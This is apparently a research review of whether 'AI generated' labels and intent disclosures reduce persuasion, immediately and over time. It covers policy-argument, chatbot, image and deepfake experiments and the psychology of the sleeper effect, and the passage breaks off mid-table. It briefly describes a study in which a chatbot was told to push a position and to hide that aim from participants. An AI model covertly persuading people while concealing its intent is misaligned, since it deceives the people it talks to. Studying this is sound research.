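# Do AI-generated labels keep protecting beliefs over time?

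## What an AI label is meant to do, and how to measure whether it lasts

An AI label is a notice that an AI system made a piece of content, or that the partner in a conversation is an AI system. Social media companies attach such labels to posts, and lawmakers in several places now require them. The labels are partly meant to make people less easily swayed by AI-generated messages. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do within minutes of people seeing the message. People use their opinions later, when they vote or argue over dinner, and by then they may remember the message but have forgotten the label.

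Suppose a woman reads a hundred words on her phone arguing that colleges should pay their athletes salaries. She learns from a label above the text that an AI model wrote it. She reads that college sports brought in $18.9 billion in 2019 and that an average college football player has a market value of $178,000 a year. A survey company asks how much she agrees with the argument, from 0 to 100, and asks her again a month later. She still remembers the $178,000 figure. Does she still remember the label, and does it still affect her answer?

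The woman is invented, but the text comes from a real experiment, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the text and corrected its factual errors by hand. They showed it, or one of three similar texts, to 1,601 Americans, some of whom first read that they would get "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". Participants reported their agreement before and after the message. The second report was an immediate test, meaning that it measured belief in the same session as the exposure. The question a month later would be a delayed test, which the experiment did not include.

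### AI labels, veracity warnings and intent disclosures

The woman learned from the label what wrote the text, but not whether the $178,000 figure is right or what the people who prompted the model wanted from her. To find out about the figure, she would need a veracity warning, which is a notice that content is false, disputed or misleading, whoever or whatever made it. She would also need an intent disclosure, which is a notice of what a system is trying to make the reader believe or do.

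*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an AI label and an intent disclosure in the same experiment. In it, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group first saw a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and identified their partner as a chatbot. Another group saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, would push a particular position, and had been told not to admit any of this during the chat. The card also reproduced the instructions.

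*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) sorts image labels by purpose. Process-based labels explain how the content was made ("generated using artificial intelligence"), while harm-based labels warn that it "could mislead people". A company that labels every AI image, including birthday cards, may only want to inform viewers, without changing their behaviour. A company that targets deceptive images wants fewer people to believe and share them. So a process-based label that changes nobody's beliefs has failed if someone was relying on it to limit persuasion, but it may still have succeeded in informing viewers.

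People seem to notice the difference in wording. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey of more than 5,100 people in five countries, who judged which of 20 kinds of content a given term covered. They associated "AI generated" with content made with AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. These associations can change in translation, since Chinese speakers took "artificial" to suggest human involvement. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Eastwood that plenty of AI content isn't misleading and that plenty of misleading content is made without AI.

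### Why less belief is not always better belief

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) argues that a source label gives people a category but no evidence about the thing itself. Readers draw conclusions about accuracy from the category anyway. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed participants 16 news headlines, half of them true, and asked them to rate either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "false" label lowered them by 9.33, so readers did not treat the two labels as equivalent. But the AI label lowered ratings of true headlines as well as false ones.

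In a second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. Participants did not rate the headlines lower when told that AI had polished the text or written a first draft, but they did when told that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article. Those who got no explanation also rated the headlines lower, apparently because they assumed that no humans were involved.

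Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested 1,354 people with posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But the groups that saw labels (one of which got some deliberately wrong ones) were less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. On a standard index of the ability to tell true from false, where zero means guessing, they scored slightly lower than people who saw no labels (0.41 compared with 0.47), a difference that is only just statistically significant. The 11,044 respondents in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also believed posts less when the AI images carried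 labels, even when the claims were true.

"Protection" should therefore be a neutral measure of how much persuasion a label prevents. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the facts in their messages, so a label that halved the messages' effect would have counted as protective even though it reduced the influence of accurate figures.

Psychologists who study persuasion use a broader term, discounting cue, for any information that gives a reader reason to distrust a message, such as a poor source or a disclaimer. A veracity warning is meant to be a discounting cue. An AI label is one only for readers who trust a text less because an AI wrote it, and some readers may trust it more. Gallegos and colleagues thought their label might suggest expertise and make the messages more persuasive. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín pooled decades of older experiments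 and had to drop studies from three reports because participants had taken the intended discounting cue as a reason for trust.

### The measure

Researchers sort people at random into three groups. The control group sees no message, the unlabelled group sees the message alone, and the labelled group sees the message with its label. Everyone answers the same question on a scale from 0 to 100 at time *t*, which is zero for the immediate test and, say, 30 days for the delayed one. Then:

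- U(t) = average belief in the unlabelled group − average belief in the control group
- L(t) = average belief in the labelled group − average belief in the control group
- P(t) = U(t) − L(t), the protection
- P(t) / U(t), the share of the message's effect that the label removes

If the control group averages 40, the unlabelled group 52 and the labelled group 46, then U is 12, L is 6, protection is 6 points and the share is one half. Kumkale and Albarracín reason from the same three groups. If a message moves people by itself but not with the cue attached, they infer that the cue suppressed its effect.

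The control group's average cancels out of P, since (52 − 40) − (46 − 40) is just 52 − 46. Researchers without a control group can therefore report protection in points, but they cannot report the share or tell whether the labelled message itself became more persuasive.

The group that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call their control chatted with the bot without any disclosure, so by the definitions above it is an unlabelled group. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in that group, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the intent disclosure. If we use those rises as U and L, the AI label gave no protection (−0.5 points), and the intent disclosure gave 6.3 points of protection, or half the unlabelled rise. Using the rises this way is reasonable for a conversation of a few minutes, when little else could have changed anyone's mind, but not over a month, because news and friends change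 minds too.

The unlabelled group must also see no labels at all. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, respondents who saw labels on only some of the content judged the rest to be more authentic. If every participant sees a mixture, the labels may make the unlabelled posts seem more authentic, and a researcher who uses those posts as the comparison will overstate the protection.

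### Three invented cases

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the immediate test first and the test a month later second.

| Invented case | U | L | Protection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled readers drop to the labelled level | 12 → 5 | 6 → 5 | 6 → 0 | 50% → 0% |
| The labelled message gains force | 12 → 8 | 2 → 6 | 10 → 2 | 83% → 25% |
| The whole message fades | 12 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 50% → 50% |

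When unlabelled readers drop to the labelled level after a month, they have lost seven points and labelled readers have lost one. This is a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between a discounted and an undiscounted message narrows over time without the discounted one needing to gain force. How bad this is depends on what the label was meant to do, because labelled readers are no more persuaded than they were on the first day, but they are now just as persuaded as they would have been without the label.

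When the labelled message becomes more persuasive over time, L rises from 2 to 6. This is an absolute sleeper effect, which means that agreement with a discounted message rises over time by more than it does in a group that never saw the message. The name goes back to research on army films in the Second World War. L is already measured relative to the control group, so any rise too large to be chance counts as an absolute sleeper effect, provided L did not start below zero. The immediate test is most misleading in this case, because on the first day the label seems to remove 10 of the message's 12 points.

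When the whole message fades, the label's protection falls by five-sixths in points but stays the same as a share, because the label still removes half of the message's now smaller effect. This technically counts as a relative sleeper effect too, since the gap has narrowed, although ordinary forgetting of the message would be enough to produce it.

Memory researchers disagree about the same question. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024) imagine one group that learns eight items and another that learns four. Each group then forgets two items, which is 25% of what the first group learned and 50% of what the second learned. The three researchers prefer to count items, which makes the losses equal. *Measuring forgetting* recounts how the psychologist Loftus took the other side by comparing forgetting to radioactive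 decay. A large and a small lump of the same material lose different amounts in a given time, but the same fraction.

For labels, it seems best to report both, along with U and L themselves. The share becomes unreliable when U is small. Gallegos and colleagues had roughly 530 people per group, and the standard errors of their average opinion changes were 0.66 points without a label and 0.75 with the AI label. If a delayed test were equally precise, a protection of 1 point would have a margin of error of about two points either way, and a U of 2 points would have a margin nearly as large, so the share could be almost anything.

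### The boomerang that fades

Agreement in the labelled group can also rise because a boomerang effect wears off. In a boomerang effect, people end up agreeing less than if they had never read the text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman and others like her react this way because they dislike a machine lecturing them about college sports. The control group averages 40 and they average 35, so L is −5. A month later the irritation has worn off and they are back at 40. Their agreement has risen by five points, although the message has persuaded nobody. If U was 12 on the first day, protection was 17 points and the share was 142%. A share above 100% indicates a boomerang effect.

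Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, drew this curve next to the sleeper effect but considered it closer to the ordinary decay of persuasion, except that the initial persuasion went in the opposite direction. Kumkale and Albarracín accordingly speak of a sleeper effect only if people who received the discounting cue initially agreed with the message at least as much as the control group did. They allow that similar processes may cause both patterns, since people may return to their earlier opinion as they forget who the source was. A fading boomerang could therefore indicate that people are forgetting the label, but not that the message is persuading them.

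A researcher who follows only the labelled group cannot tell the boomerang from the absolute sleeper effect in the table, because both appear as a rise, the first from 35 to 40 and the second from 42 to 46. The researcher needs the control group's 40 to see that the first rise starts below the baseline and the second above it. Asking for opinions before the message would reveal the initial drop to 35, but it would not explain any change during the month. If a scandal in college sports raised everyone's score by four points, the labelled group would also go from 42 to 46, and the researcher would need to see the control group move from 40 to 44 to know that L had stayed at 2.

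## Whether AI labels reduce belief in the first place

If an AI label doesn't make a message less persuasive when people first see it, forgetting the label later makes no difference. This section therefore covers tests that measured belief right after people saw the labeled message. Researchers have run many of these tests, and the results differ between written arguments, chatbots, images and videos. Even the labels that worked may have stopped working by the following week.

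### Written arguments

The texts that Gallegos and colleagues used raised support for the four policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the text, some that a human policy expert wrote it, and some were told nothing about the author. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The best estimate is therefore that the label didn't reduce persuasion, and any reduction was probably no more than 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the average rise.

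Participants noticed the label and believed it. Among those who saw it, 94.6% thought that an AI had written the text. Among those who saw no label, 31% thought that an AI had written it, 39% thought that a human had, and the rest were unsure. So the label changed what roughly six in ten readers thought about the author, yet the text changed their views about as much as it changed the views of readers who saw no label. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate readers found the text or how willing they were to share it.

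Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people don't argue about much, such as geoengineering, because weak opinions are easier to change, which should make any effect of the label easier to detect. They suspect that the result is partly due to the style of the texts, which relied on evidence and expert opinion. Readers may find such texts convincing whoever wrote them, whereas an AI label might weaken a personal story more. The average effect could also be zero because people moved in opposite directions. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, but the researchers found no such pattern by party, education or experience with AI.

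*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found that a label did not measurably change people's policy views. The 3,861 British participants came from a panel that recruits from randomly chosen addresses, so they probably represent the public better than volunteers on paid survey sites do. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. On a five-point scale, support for basic income was 0.02 points lower among those who saw the label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

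This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues did not ask about support before people read the article and had no group that read nothing. We therefore do not know whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it had no effect (U = 0 in the notation of the previous section), the label had no persuasion to prevent. Gallegos and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured a rise in support of almost ten points.

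*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis that fits these results. Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found that AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they changed people's perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, although AI did less to change what people said they intended to do. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a label, since an AI and a human may also write different messages.

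### Conversations with chatbots

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label gave no protection, while a disclosure of intent halved the bot's effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for the policy with facts and evidence over two to six rounds. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in an earlier experiment, because they wanted an effect that a disclosure could reduce. The bot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments.

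A finding of "no significant difference" may mean that two groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test to distinguish between these possibilities. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically no difference. They then tested whether the label lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points and whether it raised persuasion by at least that much, and they could reject both hypotheses. After allowing for differences between the policies, they estimated that the label raised persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. So the label may have prevented a point or two of a 12.6-point rise, but it almost certainly did not prevent half of it.

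Of the participants who were shown the label, 97.8% correctly recalled it afterwards. But they hardly needed it, since 98 to 99% of every group, including the one without any disclosure, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who were shown no label still remembered seeing one.

People who saw the intent disclosure learned something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain its effect through persuasion knowledge, a concept from a 1994 paper by Friestad and Wright that covers what people know about how and why others try to persuade them. A customer who recognises a sales pitch, rather than taking it for friendly advice, may start to wonder what the salesperson is leaving out. On this account, a notice makes people more resistant if it reveals an attempt at persuasion that they would otherwise have missed. The words "AI generated" don't reveal such an attempt,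 because people also use chatbots for things like recipes and homework.

The participants' other answers fit this account. People who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than those who saw only the AI label on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge, or awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads (by 0.49 points) and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. The AI label alone did not significantly change persuasion knowledge.

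It is less clear that arguing back protected them. Participants answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion, so some may have noticed that they hadn't changed their minds and concluded that they must have been arguing. The card also revealed the bot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. People who have just read that a bot will try to change their opinion may also not want to tell researchers that it succeeded, and in an immediate test this reluctance would look like protection.

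People also seem to resist a chatbot when they think it has taken a side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot did less to change participants' misconceptions when researchers had told them it was politically biased. Participants given the stronger of two versions of this message rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers usually call a difference of about 0.2 small.) This protection was bad because more people kept a mistaken belief.

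Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe the persuasion as similar whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. However, a summary in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a difference in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The study's 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and according to the summary, belief fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human.

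If Ballot and colleagues are right, a label could reduce a chatbot's influence when people would otherwise take it for a person. This doesn't conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding, because almost nobody in their experiment made that mistake. But it suggests that we can learn little from their result about a bot that poses as an ordinary user in a comment thread.

### Images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. After a short task meant to distract them from the post, participants rated how much they believed its main claims. The delay makes this a little stricter than a test taken straight after the post, but it is still an immediate test.

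In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "manipulated" label by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The gap between the "AI-generated" and "false" labels could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording more systematically. On average, stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, and warning that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.14. A label that did both lowered belief by 0.34, and the researchers found no sign that either statement made the other more effective.

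A plain AI label gave some protection in these experiments, but not much. We cannot say what share of the images' effect it removed, because every participant saw an image. The label had even less effect on what people said they would do, and did not significantly reduce their willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, and people scrolling through a real feed would probably miss it more often.

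Who issues the notice on an AI-generated image may not matter much. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands AI-made images about climate change and immigration. The notices came from an AI detection system, fact-checkers or other users. Across both topics, they found no significant differences in effectiveness between these sources, although notices from other users worked best on immigration. All the notices included a statement that the post was misleading, so the study compared veracity warnings from different sources more than it tested an AI label.

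### Deepfake videos

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video that appears to show people doing or saying things they never did. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes so that nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the admission. In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

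Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", along with an explanation of deepfakes. Everyone then rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone with no real evidence.

| Average rating of guilt | Experiment 1 (175 people) | Experiment 2 (275 people) | Experiment 3 (223 people) |
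|---|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |
| Confession, no warning | – | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake with specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Warned viewers who thought the deepfake was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

A dash means the experiment had no such group. The 2.00 in the third experiment comes from people who watched a real version of the confession. The 0.43 in the second includes some people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

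The second experiment has all three groups needed to calculate protection. Compared with the control group, the unwarned deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points (U), and the deepfake with the specific warning raised it by 0.91 points (L). The protection is therefore 1.52 points, or 63% of the unwarned deepfake's effect. This figure is rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. Counting only the margin of error on the 0.91, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nine-tenths.

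Clark and Lewandowsky found that the video still affected warned participants who said afterwards that it was a deepfake, so the remaining 0.91 probably does not come only from people who did not believe the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants thought the video was fake. Their average rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group, and 28 of them relied on what Carter said in the video to conclude that he was guilty. Psychologists call it continued influence when information still affects people's judgments after they have accepted that it is false.

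Clark and Lewandowsky point out a problem with this interpretation. Participants had to judge a fictional man from a fake video inside a made-up scenario. Some may have lost track of these layers, or treated the video as the clue the researchers wanted them to use. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of such confusion, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out. We should also be careful about saying that these people "believed the warning", because of the 52 who thought the first video was fake, only 22 mentioned the warning as a reason, while 32 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect.

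The warnings lowered belief in real footage too. When people in the second experiment watched a genuine recording, the average guilt rating was 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 with a false warning that it was a deepfake. In the third experiment, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. A general reminder that deepfakes exist cut the guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, even though it did not make people more likely to think that this video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people cynical about all video.

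*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and all but the control group then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less inclined to believe the politician was guilty, but they were still more inclined to believe it than the control group was.

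In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the witness. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. With both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect it had when she was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning. The warning reduced the video's effect less when the witness already seemed unreliable, perhaps because viewers had less trust to lose.

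These warnings told participants that AI was involved and also gave them reason to doubt the content. Clark and Lewandowsky explained that people in deepfakes did not really say what they appear to say, and Spearing and colleagues added that the content was "likely to be false". A label that reads only "AI generated" might have reduced belief less, but neither experiment tested one.

### Labels that lower credibility

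Wang and colleagues found that the AI label did not change support for basic income, but it lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also made people slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. Altay and Gilardi had found a drop in perceived accuracy of similar size for headlines, which they traced to readers who assumed that no human was involved.

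Health messages show the same pattern. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. Some people saw a badge and caption falsely saying that AI had generated or edited the message. Average credibility was about 6 on a seven-point scale, and the disclosure lowered it by 0.18. Captions saying "generated" and "edited" did not differ significantly in their effect, so changing a single word may not be enough to correct the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified.

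People who saw the disclosure also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less of the content, but the figure seems to refer to the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and cutting the odds by 17% would lower that to about 76%.

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism and found no consistent penalty for AI. Most of the comparisons they could extract showed no difference between news that readers attributed to AI and news attributed to humans. Only ten of the studies dealt with disclosure, and these mostly found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. Readers were more likely to become sceptical when a notice implied full automation and mentioned no human oversight. However, a small study can easily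 miss a drop of 4% of the scale, so these null results are compatible with a small penalty that is nearly always present.

In the spring of 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight science posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some of the posts appeared under a red notice that identified them as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones. Lawmakers would want the opposite effect, and the result also conflicts with the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images.

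The researchers suggest that people regard machines as objective, which makes false claims more credible, but also as cold, which makes accurate explanations less convincing. A simpler explanation may be that the label only made readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in a pilot study found credible and false posts that they found doubtful, so less confident readers would have rated both closer to the middle, lowering the ratings of accurate posts and raising those of false ones. Participants also saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, which could have made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. That could exaggerate the drop for accurate posts, but would not explain the rise for false ones.

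### Why the results differ

Studies probably disagree partly because they ask different questions. Some ask how accurate or credible a message is, while others ask whether people support the policy after reading it. A reader can doubt the author and still accept the argument. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the label lowered participants' accuracy ratings but did not change their support for the policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that policy support depends on settled political views, which one article rarely shifts.

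This can't be the whole explanation, since Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop in perceived accuracy either. A loss of credibility may also reduce persuasion, but by too little for anyone to have noticed. Suppose a text persuades people in proportion to how accurate they think it is, and a label lowers its perceived accuracy from 60 to 56 out of 100. A text that would have moved them by 10 points would then move them by about 9.3. Gallegos and colleagues had a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so they could not have detected a loss of 0.7 points.

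A label's effect also depends on whether the message is a claim of fact or an argument. A video of a confession is evidence only if the confession took place, so someone who learns that the video is fake has lost the only reason to believe it. An argument for paying college athletes depends less on who wrote it, because readers can judge the reasoning for themselves. This would explain why deepfake warnings had large effects, labels on misleading images had small ones, and labels on policy arguments had no detectable effect. Ji and Zhang's work on health messages is consistent with this. According to the summary in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for this.

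The distinction is not clear-cut, however. The text about college sports includes figures, such as a player's $178,000 market value, that most readers have to take on trust. Readers could have doubted these figures if they doubted the AI, but apparently they didn't. The deepfake warnings also contained more information than the other labels, so their larger effect may be due as much to their wording as to the kind of message.

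A label also can't have much effect on people who already know that the content comes from an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result this way, and the explanation seems convincing for chatbots that people recognise as chatbots. It doesn't explain the result for written arguments, because fewer than a third of the unlabelled readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought that an AI was the author. The label did tell readers something new, but this seems not to have affected what they thought of the policy.

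New information about persuasion doesn't always help either. Clark and Lewandowsky cite an experiment in which researchers warned people that political messages were targeted at them personally, and the warning had no significant effect on how persuasive the messages were. The intent disclosure that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study was much more specific, and participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. A shorter notice that people can dismiss immediately might have much less effect.

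Finally, some of these effects may already be out of date. Wang and colleagues ran their survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Before showing the article, they gave half of the participants a short description of the technology and its use in news. The label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points in that group, compared with about 0.24 points among the rest. Two more years of using chatbots may have similarly reduced the label's effect for much of the public.

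## When a distrusted message gains force later

Deepfake warnings removed more than half of a video's effect within minutes, whereas AI labels did not detectably reduce the effect of policy arguments. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested whether messages that people distrust at first become more persuasive over time, and usually they don't. A few experiments did find such a rise, called the absolute sleeper effect, and they have enough in common to suggest when to expect one. Their discounting cues, which gave people reason to distrust the message, were disreputable authors, editors' notes and lurid headlines rather than AI labels, so the findings apply to labels only by analogy.

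### An army film and a history class

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its soldiers a series of films called *Why We Fight*. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) asked soldiers for their opinions either five days or nine weeks after one of the films, and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* identifies the film as *The Battle of Britain*. Kumkale and Albarracín report that the film affected opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues suggested that soldiers had at first suspected the army's motives, and had later remembered the film's content but not who had made it.

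The film study is weak evidence for that explanation. It had only one source, so the researchers could not compare a trusted film-maker with a distrusted one. Soldiers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less, but Hovland and Weiss (1951) point out in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that such people may be suspicious of everything they see. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) add in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the rise appeared on only some of the opinion questions, and that the researchers gave no rule for predicting which ones. The researchers also did not measure the film's immediate effect, because they waited five days after showing it to ask any questions.

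Hovland and Weiss ran the missing comparison with students in a Yale history course. The students read four short articles about selling antihistamines without a prescription, building an atomic submarine, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher. Some copies credited the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, and others credited it to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy.

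The students learned about as many facts from distrusted authors as from trusted ones. But on the immediate test, opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted author and only 6.6% with a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss repeated the questionnaire four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions. At four weeks, according to the summary in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, the author's credibility no longer mattered.

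To see whether the distrusted articles had themselves gained force, we need a measure that works across different questionnaires. Psychologists use *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

*d* = (average at the delayed test − average at the immediate test) / standard deviation

If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a *d* of 0.08 is a rise of 2 points and a *d* of 0.40 is a rise of 10. Researchers also use *d* to compare two groups measured at the same time, by putting the groups' averages in the formula instead.

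Kumkale and Albarracín calculated a rise for the distrusted authors on all four of Hovland and Weiss's topics: 0.13 for cinemas, 0.14 for antihistamines, 0.28 for submarines and 0.32 for steel. Any of these rises could be due to chance. The two larger ones came on the topics where the distrusted author had at first made no net gain (0% for submarines and −3.8% for steel). On the other two topics, the distrusted author had some success immediately. Later researchers found the same pattern, which four topics alone cannot establish.

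If people agree more with a distrusted message over time because they no longer think of its source, reminding them of the source should reverse the increase. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953, in what became the classic evidence for reinstatement. Agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people they reminded of the source just before the delayed test, and rose by 0.11 among people they did not remind. Both changes are in the expected direction, but on Kumkale and Albarracín's figures neither is distinguishable from zero, and the difference between them could also be due to chance.

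A related experiment by Weber (1972) varied how often a text named its dubious source. After seven weeks, agreement had fallen by 0.76 standard deviations among people who had read the source's name 22 times, and had barely changed among those who had read it twice. But the first group had been more persuaded at the start, so their agreement had further to fall. After three weeks, the two groups had changed by almost the same amount.

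### Seven failures

Gillig and Greenwald believed in the sleeper effect and planned to use it in a study of how people reject persuasion. About three-quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on their shelves presented it as an established fact. When the effect failed to appear, they kept trying, eventually running seven versions of the experiment with 656 participants in total.

Gillig and Greenwald showed participants a videotape that argued against widespread penicillin use, against annual medical check-ups or for massive daily doses of vitamin C. They attributed some of these talks to a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In later versions, they instead told people that the content was not necessarily factual. Over the next 10 to 14 days, agreement among people who received these cues stayed flat. The combined data had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point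 on a 15-point scale, so small samples don't explain this result.

In one version, agreement did increase, but only because the vitamin C talk had at first pushed people away from its position and that effect was fading. At the delayed test, people who had heard the talk still agreed less than people who had heard nothing, so Gillig and Greenwald were right not to count the increase as a sleeper effect.

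Agreement did fall significantly among people who had heard the same talks from a "leading medical researcher", unless they had heard counterarguments beforehand. This drop narrowed the gap between the trusted and distrusted sources, which makes it a relative sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald thought this could explain the earlier findings too. They noted that nobody since 1949 had reported a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. A literature review published a year earlier, *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973), had found the effect only under restrictive conditions, in subsets of people with particular personalities.

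### Four conditions

A null result is informative only if the effect had a chance to occur. Gruder and colleagues (1978), in *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect*, set out what a fair test requires. Pratkanis and colleagues quote their four conditions, which amount to these:

1. The message has a substantial effect on people who receive it without the cue.
2. The cue cancels this effect completely at first.
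3. People come to separate the message from the cue.
4. They do so soon enough that the message can still persuade them.

In the notation for protection, U must start high and L must start near zero. When people stop connecting the cue with the message, U must still be higher than L was at the start.

Gruder and colleagues had students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underline its main points. The students then read a notice that undermined the article, rated how trustworthy the source was, and gave their opinions. In some versions the notice was a disclaimer from the editor. In others the researchers tried to irritate readers with phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe". They also tried one article about a traffic rule on turning at red lights. The delayed test came about six weeks later.

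The table gives Kumkale and Albarracín's figures for these experiments. "Effect at first" is L at the immediate test, in standard deviations. It compares people who received the message and the cue with people who received no message.

| Topic and cue | Effect at first | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day week, irritating phrases and a disclaimer that restated the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
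| Four-day week, disclaimer (first experiment) | −0.01 | +0.44 |
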